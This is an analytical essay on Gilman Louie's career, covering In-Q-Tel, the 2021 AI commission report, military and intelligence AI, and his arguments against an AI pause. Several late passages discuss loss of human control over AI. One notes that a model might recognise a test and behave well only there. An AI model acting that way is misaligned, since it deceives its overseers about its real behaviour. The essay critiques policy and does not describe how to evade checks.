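# Gilman Louie on AI, technology competition and US national security

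## From video games to In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund

Gilman Louie is an American venture capitalist and former video game publisher. He was the first chief executive of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit venture fund set up in 1999 with government money to bring commercial technology to the CIA and other US intelligence agencies. He has since invested private money in start-ups and advised Congress, a president and a secretary of state. This mix of investing and government work is the main reason people in both Washington and Silicon Valley listen to his views on artificial intelligence and competition with China. Much of what he now recommends resembles what In-Q-Tel tried first, so the fund is a fair place to start testing his ideas.

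Louie founded his first company, Nexa, in 1981 while still at college. His F-16 Fighting Falcon (1984) began a series of flight simulators that ran until 1998. Nexa merged with Spectrum HoloByte in 1986. With Louie as chairman, the company published the Soviet puzzle game Tetris under a licence that others disputed. Hasbro bought the business in 1998 and put Louie in charge of its Games.com group. He ran In-Q-Tel from September 1999 until January 2006, then co-founded Alsop Louie Partners, a San Francisco firm that invests in young technology companies. From 2018 to 2021 he sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the AI commission), which Congress created to advise on AI and defence. He later co-founded America's Frontier Fund, which invests in chips and other technology based on new science or hardware.

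### Why the CIA wanted a venture fund

In the 1950s and 1960s the CIA advanced technology with spy planes and the Corona satellites. By the late 1990s commercial companies led in software, and the agency had trouble buying from them. According to the CIA's account, *In-Q-Tel*, small firms often refused government work because of the cost of complying with the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchases. Sue Gordon, the CIA officer who got the fund running, told German (2025), in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, that the buying system was "tuned for the big guys in the defense industrial base".

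Ruth David, the CIA's head of science and technology, had the original idea for In-Q-Tel, and the agency's director, George Tenet, backed it. Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, set up the corporation in February 1999. Louie joined that September, though people often introduce him as the founder.

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies that have little revenue and could not easily borrow from a bank. Most of these companies disappoint, so the investors make their money from the few that grow enormously, when a larger company buys them or they list on the stock market. The investors usually advise the companies and often take a seat on the board.

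In-Q-Tel used the venture capital method for a different purpose. It is a charity in tax law, with its own trustees and no shareholders. The CIA funded it through yearly contracts, the first worth $28.7 million, under an agreement outside the normal purchasing rules. In-Q-Tel could sign deals without the agency's approval, but it took on only unclassified work and looked for products that could also sell commercially. Half of any net profit was to go back into In-Q-Tel's projects and half into other technology that the CIA chose.

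Louie's arrival changed which companies approached In-Q-Tel. It had first hired firms to assemble existing products, then asked bidders to meet set requirements. SAIC, a traditional contractor, won two of those projects. In late September 1999 Louie gave interviews to the New York Times and the Washington Post, and the resulting articles described In-Q-Tel as the CIA's venture capitalist. More than 250 small firms promptly sent in ideas.

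That episode comes from Business Executives for National Security's *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001), the fullest public description of In-Q-Tel's early years. It is the report of a 30-member panel that reviewed the fund after Congress demanded an independent assessment. The panel thought the venture label misleading, and In-Q-Tel's accounts support that view. By March 2001 it had spent or committed about $54.5 million, including only $2.6 million for shares and $30.1 million for programmes, pilots and prototypes. The panel thought the nearest private equivalent was the investment arm of a large technology company, which backs start-ups whose products the parent may need.

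### From an agency's need to a product in use

The work began in the In-Q-Tel Interface Center, a liaison office of 13 employees inside the CIA. Its staff canvassed the agency's 80 or more offices, held about 100 interviews and gathered some 500 requests. They dropped those that were too secret to describe and merged the rest into a short list of general problems, the "Problem Set", which became part of In-Q-Tel's contract. The list for 2000 included searching public sources, recovering data from digital media, and maps.

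In-Q-Tel's staff then surveyed the market for companies working on those problems and examined the technology and business of the most promising. The trustees or their finance committee had to approve any investment above $250,000. The CIA's liaison office could comment but had no veto.

Unlike ordinary venture capital firms, In-Q-Tel had to include a "work product" in every deal. The company it funded promised to deliver something in return, such as a feasibility study, a test version or its existing product adapted to the agency's need. In-Q-Tel often negotiated a stake in the company as well, but it could not buy shares solely for the financial return.

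Start-ups had no access to the CIA's networks, so In-Q-Tel and the liaison office built stand-ins for them, using unclassified scenarios and data of the type and volume an analyst would handle. A product that passed went into a limited pilot inside the agency, then to its intended users. If they wanted to keep it, the CIA bought it under a separate contract. The company also sold a commercial version, and the agency expected to save money because other customers would share the cost of updates and support.

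Keyhole, a California mapping company, is the best-known investment of Louie's tenure. Its software streamed satellite and aerial images over the internet, letting users zoom from space down to street level on an ordinary computer. Its graphics came from flight simulation, a field Louie knew well. Keyhole said that it was founded in 2001 and that its first funding came from Sony Broadband.

The government customer was the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), which made maps and analysed satellite pictures for the military and the intelligence services. NIMA had become an In-Q-Tel partner through the CIA in the summer of 2002. In-Q-Tel (2003) announced in June 2003 that it had invested in Keyhole that February. It had bought shares and arranged for the company to adopt data standards that would let the program read more government maps. Within two weeks, according to a NIMA director,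 the agency had the software in use at the Pentagon, and it went on to support US troops in Iraq. Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and released the product as Google Earth in 2005. In-Q-Tel received Google shares from the sale and later sold 5,636 of them, but its announcement did not include the amount invested, so outsiders cannot calculate the return.

The case shows how fast the model could be under favourable conditions. Two weeks is too short to build anything new, so Keyhole's program must have been close to ready when In-Q-Tel arrived. The company already had a backer and paying customers in property and television. In-Q-Tel plausibly added an introduction and some adaptation, but crediting it with the existence of Google Earth is much harder. It has a better claim to that kind of credit for a product with a tiny market, such as a microphone that fits over a back tooth. Peter Hadrovic,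 whose company makes the microphone, told German that it would not exist without In-Q-Tel's 2009 investment.

### The record and the critics

Several members of the 2001 panel were sceptical at the start, including some from investment firms that might have seen In-Q-Tel as a subsidised rival. The panel held more than 100 interviews over six months and concluded that the model made sense and that the risk was worth taking for the taxpayer. In two years In-Q-Tel had looked at more than 750 proposals, signed contracts with 23 companies, brought five technologies to the CIA for use or demonstration and started three pilots. One product helped officials brief the president-elect during the 2000–01 transition. Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001) put the CIA's payments by June 2001 at about $81 million.

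The panel cautioned that the CIA had trouble adopting In-Q-Tel's products. A product bound for the agency's classified network had to pass up to six review boards and 136 steps. Many offices had not budgeted for the products, and some lacked the staff to install them. Analysts learned more about In-Q-Tel from the press than from their own agency, and some managers resented its budget as a "tax" on theirs. The panel put most of the blame on the CIA and told it to simplify its procedures. It also advised In-Q-Tel to find a named user before investing, because at least one product had reached its intended user, who was not interested in it.

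This defence of In-Q-Tel has a drawback, because the CIA had itself written that the venture would count as a failure if line managers did not use the products, however well the companies did in the market. There is little early evidence that In-Q-Tel passed that test, and the panel found that Congress, the CIA and In-Q-Tel did not agree on how to measure success. The panel also advised In-Q-Tel to prove itself at the CIA before taking on other agencies, and NIMA joined about a year later.

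The later numbers are larger, but they count only investments. In-Q-Tel backed more than 80 companies under Louie's leadership, including the data-analysis firm Palantir, according to an AI commission biography of him in records that EPIC (2020), a privacy group, obtained from the commission. German reported that by 2025 the total had passed 800 and included 32 of the companies on an annual list of 100 fast-growing defence start-ups. Steve Bowsher, In-Q-Tel's current chief executive, says the real goal is "pilots and adoptions". German described several pilots and adoptions but gave no overall rate.

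In-Q-Tel also says that private investors put in around $40 for each dollar it invests. The comparable figure in 2001 was $2.15. In-Q-Tel told the 2001 panel that it preferred companies other venture investors had already backed, so some of that money would have come anyway, and the ratio is not a reliable measure of In-Q-Tel's influence.

A second criticism concerns conflicts of interest. In August 2016 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of In-Q-Tel, part of which the blog Climateer Investing reposted as *The CIA's Venture-Capital Firm, Like Its Sponsor, Operates in the Shadows* (2016). The newspaper found that almost half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had financial ties to companies in its portfolio, and that the fund had invested at least 17 times in businesses linked to a trustee. In one case, Charles Boyd, a retired general, joined the boards of both In-Q-Tel and Forterra, a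 virtual-reality company, in 2006. He recommended Forterra to In-Q-Tel, which invested the next year. Forterra found few commercial customers and closed in 2010.

In-Q-Tel replied that trustees must disclose such ties and stay out of the decision, and that people without industry ties would be little use in finding technology. Boyd said he had taken no part in the vote and had received only $5,000 from Forterra, as it closed. The case came after Louie's time at In-Q-Tel, and it looks more like a poor investment than a corrupt one. But the rules let a trustee steer public money towards a company whose board he sat on, as long as he disclosed the tie, which a government purchasing officer could not do.

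During Louie's years, In-Q-Tel instead paid part of its employees' compensation into a fund that invested alongside it, and barred trustees from taking part. Business Executives for National Security accepted the scheme as a way to compete with the stock options that technology companies offer. But it gave staff a personal stake in a company's commercial success, which could differ from its usefulness to the CIA.

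The public has to take In-Q-Tel's value largely on trust because the fund keeps so much secret. Of the 325 investments it had made by 2016, it kept more than 100 secret. It has never published the total it has invested, which Fortune estimated from tax filings at $1.8 billion or more. A spy agency has an obvious reason to hide what it buys, but the secrecy also covers failed products and the prices paid.

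In an article that the mailing list Information Security News reposted in January 2002, Louie recalled long debates with CIA staff about what they would have to give up to adopt new tools quickly. The attacks of September 11 ended those debates. "Speed is everything now," he said. Stanford's *How The CIA Began Investing In Silicon Valley* summarises a later interview in which he said that winning over the intelligence agencies was just as hard as persuading founders to work with the government. He also argued that the United States must rethink how it works with private companies, because its adversaries are moving quickly in AI and cybersecurity.

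The panel's findings support Louie's view of the agency's culture, but they are harder to reconcile with the idea that a fund like In-Q-Tel can change that culture by itself. Louie says it took an attack on the country to make the CIA want what In-Q-Tel was already offering.

### Advisory posts

Since then, Louie has had influence partly through advisory boards. In May 2022 President Biden appointed him to the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who tell the president how well the intelligence agencies are working. The board's advice is not public, so the public cannot know what Louie recommended or whether it mattered. The White House announced President Trump's new members, led by former congressman Devin Nunes, in *President Trump Announces the President's Intelligence Advisory Board* (2025), so Louie's seat has almost certainly lapsed.

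In June 2022 he also joined the State Department's Foreign Affairs Policy Board, which gives the secretary of state outside advice on foreign policy. A 2024 biography from the Markle Foundation still listed him as a member, but it is unclear whether he remains one in late 2026.

He chaired the board of visitors of the National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence staff and awards degrees. According to George Mason University, he helped move it from the Defense Intelligence Agency to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI judged the university's work too narrow to need a separate institution, and in March 2026 it became a college of the National Defense University. His role as chair appears to have ended with that change.

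Louie chaired the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that works on nuclear weapons and science policy, for longer than anyone else in its history. On October 30, 2026, the federation made him chair emeritus, an honorary title, and Kumar Garg took over as interim chair.

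## The 2021 AI commission report and the use of AI in defence and intelligence

Louie's seat on the AI commission left the fullest public record of any of his advisory posts. Congress created the commission (NSCAI) in the defence authorisation act for 2019, the annual law that sets military policy. Its remit ranged from research funding and data-sharing to the ethics and risks of military use of AI.

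### How the commission worked

Congress and the executive branch nominated the commission's 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The other members included Safra Catz, who ran the software company Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; and senior AI scientists from Microsoft and Google. Two members, Louie and Chris Darby, had ties to In-Q-Tel, where Darby was chief executive at the time.

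The commissioners started work in spring 2019 and, according to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, did not want to wait until the end to give advice. They sent Congress interim reports and quarterly memos, and lawmakers adopted some of the proposals before the final report came out. The commission also held five public sessions and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. It called transparency one of its two guiding principles, but it was open partly because of legal pressure. The privacy group EPIC sued for access, and in June 2020 a federal court ruled that the commission had to hold open meetings and give the public its records.

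The commission divided its work into "lines of effort". In the transcript of a House hearing, U.S. House of Representatives' *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jim Langevin, the congressman who chaired it, introduced Louie as a commissioner whose lines of effort were protecting and building on AI advantages, global cooperation, and threats and responses to them. Louie said at the hearing that he had also co-written a report on 5G mobile networks for the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group. The commissioners reached consensus on the final report, so outsiders cannot tell which recommendations were his.

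### What the final report recommended

The final report came out in March 2021. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They considered China America's equal in many areas of AI and ahead in some applications, and took seriously its ambition to lead the world within a decade. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* put much of the blame on the US government, which was "not organizing or investing to win". The commissioners wanted a new White House council, reporting to the vice president, to set strategy for AI and related technologies.

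The commission's best-known target was for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be AI-ready by 2025. Work told the House hearing that this meant having "the foundation in place for the widespread integration of AI", a more modest goal than "AI-ready" suggests. Troops and civilian staff would have basic digital skills, and developers across the department would share a secure cloud, data, trained models and computing power. Work also wanted a fund to carry prototypes across the "valley of death", the gap between a product that works in a trial and one that the armed forces buy. In-Q-Tel had faced the same gap at the CIA twenty years earlier.

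The commission wanted federal spending on AI research to reach $40 billion a year. Most would go to civilian research, where funding would double each year from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. The Pentagon would spend $8 billion a year by 2025 and devote 3.4% of its budget to science and technology. About $35 billion more would help rebuild chipmaking in the United States. Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion "a modest down payment" and envisaged hundreds of billions in federal spending in the years ahead.

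The recruitment plans were cheap by comparison, but would be slow to produce results. The commission saw the lack of skilled people as the government's most obvious AI problem. It proposed a Digital Service Academy, a free university whose graduates would owe five years of government service. Work put the initial investment at $40 million. Mignon Clyburn, the commissioner who presented the plan, said the first class might take seven years to graduate, which would mean about 2028. Elise Stefanik, a senior Republican at the hearing, asked what could be done before 2025. Clyburn suggested larger scholarship schemes and a reserve of civilian experts who would work for the government at least 38 days a year. Work said the Pentagon already had many good programmers in uniform and needed to identify them.

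The commission rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* quotes the commission's view that a ban was "neither feasible nor currently in the interests of the United States". The commissioners believed well-designed and tested weapons could comply with the laws of war. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, they also thought a treaty would deny the United States and its allies the benefit of such weapons in future conflicts. They preferred rigorous testing, international standards, and talks with rivals about how AI might make a crisis more dangerous.

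The commission was stricter about nuclear weapons. In a passage that HSToday quotes, it asked the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise their use, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Work went further at the hearing, saying that a human would always make decisions over human life. He cited a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". That wording is looser than his promise, because someone still has to decide what is appropriate, and could decide that approving a whole mission is enough.

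### Louie's case for adoption

Louie testified at the same hearing, on March 12, 2021. In his opening statement, he presented the commission's proposals for dealing with threats, including AI-enabled defences against cyberattacks and a round-the-clock centre to counter disinformation. His answers to questions show more of his own thinking.

One congressman asked about botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals and states use in attacks. Louie said that AI-driven botnets operate at machine speed against defences that still have "people in the loop rather than on the loop". A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop watches the system act and steps in if something goes wrong. Louie called the slower arrangement, with people in the loop, a losing strategy. He also wanted the United States to "defend forward", working with allies to impose consequences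 on attackers, because it could not stop attacks with stronger barriers alone.

He took the argument further in 2022, when he was running America's Frontier Fund. In CyberScoop's *White House backed fund promises to accelerate ‘deep tech’ advancements in cybersecurity*, he predicted that cyber conflict would become "machine on machine" over the next five or six years. He had an interest in the forecast because the fund planned to invest in technology for that kind of conflict. However, he had made much the same argument to Congress a year earlier.

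Louie set a different rule for weapons. He told the House that the United States must comply with international humanitarian law and hold commanders accountable for any autonomous weapons they deploy. It is hard to see how that rule would work at the speed he expects in cyber conflict. The damage from an automatic defence that blocks the wrong traffic is usually reversible, but a weapon's mistake may kill people, and a commander who has no time to intervene has little control over it. Louie did not explain to the committee how accountability would work in that case.

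In May 2021 Louie spoke on a panel at Brookings, a Washington think tank. The transcript, Brookings' *A National Strategy for AI Innovation* (2021), records his view that AI stands to make "its greatest contribution to the intelligence community". The commission had reached the same judgement in NSCAI's *The Final Report*. Louie said the benefit would extend across the whole intelligence cycle, and he named four stages: tasking (deciding what to find out), collection (gathering the information), analysis (working out what it means) and dissemination (getting the findings to people who can act on them).

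Louie described the intelligence cycle as a whole as making sense of large amounts of data from many places. He said that people tend to think of intelligence as reports such as the president's daily briefing, but that cyberattacks and disinformation happen in real time, and AI could help human analysts understand the data quickly enough to respond. He added that adversaries might use AI to spread false information and hide their intentions, so the United States would need better AI than theirs.

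That last point is also a reason for caution. Two months earlier, Louie had warned Congress that attackers would start to feed disinformation to machines "to make machines do the wrong thing". An agency that uses AI at every stage gives attackers more places to try this, and a false item that gets through collection could reach a briefing before anyone notices. Louie called testing and validation critical, citing self-driving cars as an example. But intelligence analysis is harder to test than driving, because an analyst may wait years to learn whether a judgement about a foreign leader's intentions was right.

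Louie thought the main obstacles were people and purchasing. He told the House that junior officers were leaving because their superiors did not understand what AI could do. Louie, a former game publisher, also said that enlisted troops already knew AI from video games and needed a way to earn certificates in it. The Pentagon bought software in large upgrades, as if it were hardware, although software needs continual work.

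In a written answer to Congressman Seth Moulton, Louie advised the Defense Department to buy commercial products whenever possible and to pay for custom ones only when the market had nothing suitable. He also advised it to publish an unclassified list of military problems that companies might solve. This was In-Q-Tel's method on a much larger scale, and the CIA's early trouble adopting In-Q-Tel's products suggests that a good list of problems would not be enough to get products into use.

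At Brookings he also appealed to democratic values. He said that American officers and enlisted troops make critical decisions for themselves and that AI could help them decide better, while rival powers would use it for central control. But a system that gives a platoon leader better information can also let headquarters watch the platoon more closely.

### Suchman's critique and the commission's answer

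Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist and professor emerita at Lancaster University, thought the commission had left out the most basic questions. In the 1980s she had helped organise computer professionals against automating the command of nuclear weapons. She wrote a critique of six premises she believed the commission had not examined, then discussed them with Hendrix (2021) in an interview in *AI and National Security*.

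Suchman disputes that dominance in AI makes a country safe. She says that the United States already spends as much on defence as the next ten countries together, and that militarism may create some of the hostility it is supposed to guard against. She also objects to calling the competition with China an arms race. She argues that the phrase makes spending on AI look necessary, which suits weapons developers, and leaves no room to ask how both sides might de-escalate.

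Giving the commission's position in their letter, Schmidt and Work wrote, "We should embrace the AI competition." They expected competition to speed up innovation. They wanted countries to race together towards goals such as new vaccines, but insisted that the United States must win where AI intensifies its rivalry with China. The commission had been more defensive in its 2019 interim report, where it denied "glorifying the prospect of AI-enabled warfare" and said that the choices of America's competitors obliged it to consider military uses (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2019).

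China's government published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, before the commission existed, so the commission did not invent the rivalry. But Suchman's argument is also about what the United States does next, because American spending and weapons affect how far the competition goes. The commission partly accepted this when it recommended talks with Russia and China. It was less willing to accept limits on American weapons, and it argued against a treaty on the assumption that the United States would lose more than it gained.

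Suchman also questioned the commission's independence. Its members came largely from technology companies, defence and intelligence agencies, and universities with Pentagon funding, and she said they all had an interest in more money for AI. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, Google's Andrew Moore and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz abstained from the chapters on the foundations of military AI and public investment in AI research because of perceived conflicts of interest. Louie was an investor in technology companies, and a year later he was leading a fund for several of the fields in which the commission had urged more investment. Suchman acknowledged that the members had the necessary expertise. Her objection is a good reason to seek outside estimates of the sums they proposed, but it does not show that their findings were wrong.

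Suchman's most serious disagreement with the commission concerns targeting. Work told the House that AI would make targeting more precise and so reduce civilian casualties. Suchman replies that hitting a chosen target accurately is different from choosing the right one. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs because people agree on which is which, but people often disagree about who is a combatant, especially where fighters wear no uniform, and more data will not settle that. She also described AI as essentially data analysis, which is less convincing now that the models have improved. Her targeting argument does not depend on that description, since even an excellent model would need someone to decide who counts as a combatant.

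The commission warned that AI would cut the time for decisions from minutes to seconds, and concluded that the United States needed more AI. Suchman would instead negotiate agreements that slow warfare down and leave time for second thoughts. Louie's argument about botnets follows the commission's logic, which is more convincing for cyber defence than for weapons, because states can agree to limit a weapon but criminals with botnets will not join such agreements.

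### What has happened since 2021

WBUR's *Gilman Louie On The Global AI Warfare And Its Ethical Challenges*, which accompanied a long radio interview with Louie in July 2021, said the final report had appeared to "surprisingly little fanfare". Officials paid more attention to the report. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told CyberScoop in 2022 that it was "the foundational report on this stuff".

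Congress had acted on some of the commission's advice even earlier. At Brookings, Senator Joni Ernst, who co-sponsored the legislation that set up the commission, counted at least 20 of its recommendations in the 2021 defence act. Langevin counted 13 provisions from a single batch of early proposals, most of them about the workforce. The act became law before the commission published its final report, so both figures reflect its interim work. By one estimate, Congress and the executive branch had carried out about a fifth of all the commission's recommendations by December 2024.

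Funding came more slowly. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer endorsed spending $32 billion a year on non-defence AI, the level the commission had wanted the government to reach by 2026. The endorsement showed that the idea still had support, but it provided no funds.

It is hard to say whether the Pentagon met the 2025 target, because the commission left the department to set its own goals for readiness. In 2022 Colonel Candice Frost, who ran an intelligence centre at US Cyber Command, said that business was much further ahead. By March 2026 the military was using AI in a major conflict in Iran, which *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discussed as America's first full-scale AI war. The military was already testing fully autonomous weapons, but the public still did not know which decisions it had automated or how well the systems performed.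 The war is strong evidence that the armed forces had adopted AI, but it does not show that they had the testing and trained staff the commission also wanted.

Louie was right at Brookings that AI would be very useful in intelligence, but the gains have been less even across the intelligence cycle than he suggested. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes a CIA platform, OSIRIS, that uses language models to summarise huge amounts of public information and answer analysts' questions. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years. Adoption has been easiest with satellite images, intercepted signals and public sources, which supply plenty of data. Recruiting and running spies is harder to speed up, as are the methods analysts use to test their conclusions.

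The Pentagon's relations with AI companies have also become more difficult. At the 2021 hearing, Mike Rogers, a Republican congressman, asked Louie whether private firms even wanted to work with the government on national security. Louie replied that many did and some would opt out, "and that's the American way". He said the United States, unlike China, did not compel them.

Five years later Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier that develops the Claude models, sought assurances that the government would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's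 designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The dispute shows a problem with the policy of buying commercial AI whenever possible, because the department may also have to accept the seller's conditions. In his written answer to Moulton, Louie had told the Pentagon to think in terms of "partnerships" and "mutual interests" instead of reliance on private firms, but he did not discuss what should happen when those interests conflict.

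## Competing with China and the case against an AI pause

Louie made his fullest public case for speed in March 2023, two years after the final report, in an onstage conversation with Peter Diamandis at Abundance360, a private summit that Diamandis runs. Diamandis (2023) released the conversation that July as an episode of the podcast *Moonshots*. ChatGPT had been out for less than four months when they spoke, and Louie said that people in Washington were only just waking up to AI. He thought the United States was not moving fast enough.

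### Why Louie wants the United States to move faster

Louie bases his argument on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He used to take a group to China every year, and he saw mayors and governors putting large sums into AI, recruiting specialists and planning whole cities around it. He thought China had its "Sputnik moment" when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, and that America had its own later, with ChatGPT.

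He then argued that no model is neutral. People judge by mental shortcuts, and whoever chooses the data and trains the model builds similar shortcuts into it. That generation of models would therefore carry Chinese, American or European biases, and Louie wanted them biased "the way we want them biased". He used the word "harmony" to show how much the cultures differed. He thought it reasonable that Chinese officials use AI to get the rubbish collected on time, but did not like that they also use it to score and track citizens.

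The bias matters because other countries will build on somebody's platform, much as programs run on an operating system. Louie said that America "got there first" with ChatGPT but that Chinese companies and officials were quicker to apply new technology. He said the world could end up building on Chinese platforms unless Western countries sped up.

Louie's point about bias is sound but limited. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so at least one government deliberately builds its values into AI. But it is unclear who "we" refers to. Later in the talk, Louie criticized American companies for applying their own ethics "blindly" in Europe. By that reasoning, a French ministry also has grounds to be wary of an American model.

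The platform argument was partly right, though speed may be the wrong remedy. Tim Fist, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2025 that China was distributing models nearly as capable as the best "globally, fast, and for free". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented China as a collaborator in AI at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Chinese models spread while American ones were still better, so their price and openness must have mattered a good deal. Users can also retrain an open model, which gives its maker less control than the owner of an ordinary platform has, although most users probably never try.

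### Leading and winning

Diamandis asked how important it was for the United States to win the AI arms race with China. Louie replied that winning and losing was the wrong way to think about it, and compared the contest to a game of chess or Go in its first few moves. Later, while discussing the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which he said were the first of any military, he said that "the goal is to lead, not to win", because only a finite game can be won and this one has no end. To him, leading seems to include setting rules that others will want to follow.

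Louie dropped the distinction before the talk was over, saying "we want to win" and then explaining that he meant winning a competition for leadership. The AI commission had also wanted the country to win. In a keynote at the FiRe technology conference in late 2023, Louie compared open societies with autocracies and concluded, "I think we win out" (transcript in SNS's *Cyber-Attacks*).

Still, the distinction matters, because "lead, not win" weakens Louie's own case for hurry. Almost any risk may look worth taking in a race where the first to finish takes everything, but in a race with no end, a country that loses a few months can make them up. His best reply is the platform argument, because countries that commit to a Chinese system early may find it expensive to leave.

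### How far ahead the United States is

By 2026 the American lead was small. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in May that a Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the US frontier. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei had said in January that China was the country most likely to overtake the United States.

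Anthropic also warned in May that Chinese labs could cut the gap to a few months, according to a summary from Fudan University. They might do so by exploiting loopholes in export controls, renting computing power abroad, or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Anthropic competes with these labs and wants stricter controls, so it has an interest in issuing the warning. But its estimate of the current gap is close to the government's, and neither estimate fits President Trump's claim in September that America was leading China "by a lot".

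Some analysts doubt that the United States and China are pursuing the same goal. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to practical use, not to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If computing power and AGI were all that mattered, the United States would have a decisive advantage. The same article notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI, so officials' goals don't fully predict what Chinese companies will build.

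Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) puts the United States ahead in software and AI agents and China ahead in physical AI (robots and other machines). Louie's remark that China applies technology faster has therefore held up fairly well. The remark is also a reason not to treat faster training of frontier models as the main answer. If China's advantage lies in applying technology, the United States has more to gain from getting existing AI into factories and offices, which is closer to what Louie worked on at In-Q-Tel.

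### The nine-year-old and the moratorium

Louie told Diamandis about a phone call from someone he would not name, who wanted a moratorium on AI until people had figured it out. The caller complained that AI acted like a nine-year-old and made stupid remarks, yet could put together dangerous combinations that might help someone build a weapon. Louie answered that a moratorium would not work because companies already had the technology and the code was open for anyone to use.

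Louie then used the comparison of AI to a nine-year-old to argue against a pause. When a nine-year-old throws food and has a tantrum, he said, her parents do not kill her but train her, set rules and get her to think about right and wrong. He wanted every country, including America's competitors, to mature AI in this way so that it became "smarter". He cited the war in Ukraine, where "dumber is deadly" because cruder weapons cause more casualties. He wanted to go faster because, he said, the danger lies between the nine-year-old and the 30-year-old.

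The comparison holds only if judgement grows along with ability. It usually does in children, though parents also lose control of their children as they grow up, and accept this because most turn out well enough. Louie did not say why the same should hold for AI. A more accurate weapon may well kill fewer bystanders, but accuracy is little evidence that a system that can make its own plans will stay within its instructions. Louie never asked whether training more capable systems also keeps them under human control, and this is the largest gap in his case.

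People who wanted a pause also had a good answer to Louie's point about open code. That same month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They could do that without recalling code that was already public. OpenAI had not released GPT-4's code, and only a few companies could afford to train anything stronger. Louie said at FiRe later that year that compute had turned out to matter more than data. If so, a pause would need the agreement of only a small number of companies.

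Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raised a stronger objection in a podcast with Jon Bateman, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025). He argued that superintelligent AI could kill all humans within our lifetimes and that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop it. If he is right, the United States gains nothing by building it before China, because the builders' values would make no difference. Many researchers think he is too sure of the outcome, and a joint halt would need inspections that no one has tried. But Louie's argument depends on the leading country being able to control what it builds, and he gave no reason to think it could.

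Louie doubted that AI could be checked by explaining how it works, and compared the idea that AI is explainable to "clean coal". He thought neural networks were much like his child, who says she doesn't know when he asks why she ate all her candy at once. He said the networks could become more transparent but would remain statistical. Developers would then have to judge a model mostly by how it behaves, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model may be able to recognise the test. Amodei considers "how well we can look inside it" one of the factors that determine whether people lose control of AI.

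Louie was also relaxed about mistakes. When he asked a chatbot to list his awards, it included three medals he did not have, one of them a presidential medal for innovation. He joked that he had taken the list to the White House and asked for delivery. He called such hallucinations a form of creativity. An intelligence analyst could hardly see them that way, though the description may be true of a game designer's assistant.

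Despite his call to go "faster", Louie wanted rules to stop people from using AI to build "the next toxin to kill everybody". But he said each government's first instinct was wrong: officials in Brussels wanted to regulate AI, Americans would let people sue, and China's leaders worried that a chatbot might depart from the party line. He advised companies to regulate themselves before somebody else decided what responsible use meant.

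Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a similar fear but reaches a different conclusion. He told lawmakers that an accident without federal rules in place would lead to "really, really extreme overregulation," according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. He therefore wanted a federal framework before any accident. Clark's position is easier to defend, since a company that regulates itself strictly can lose business to one that does not.

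### The pauses of 2026

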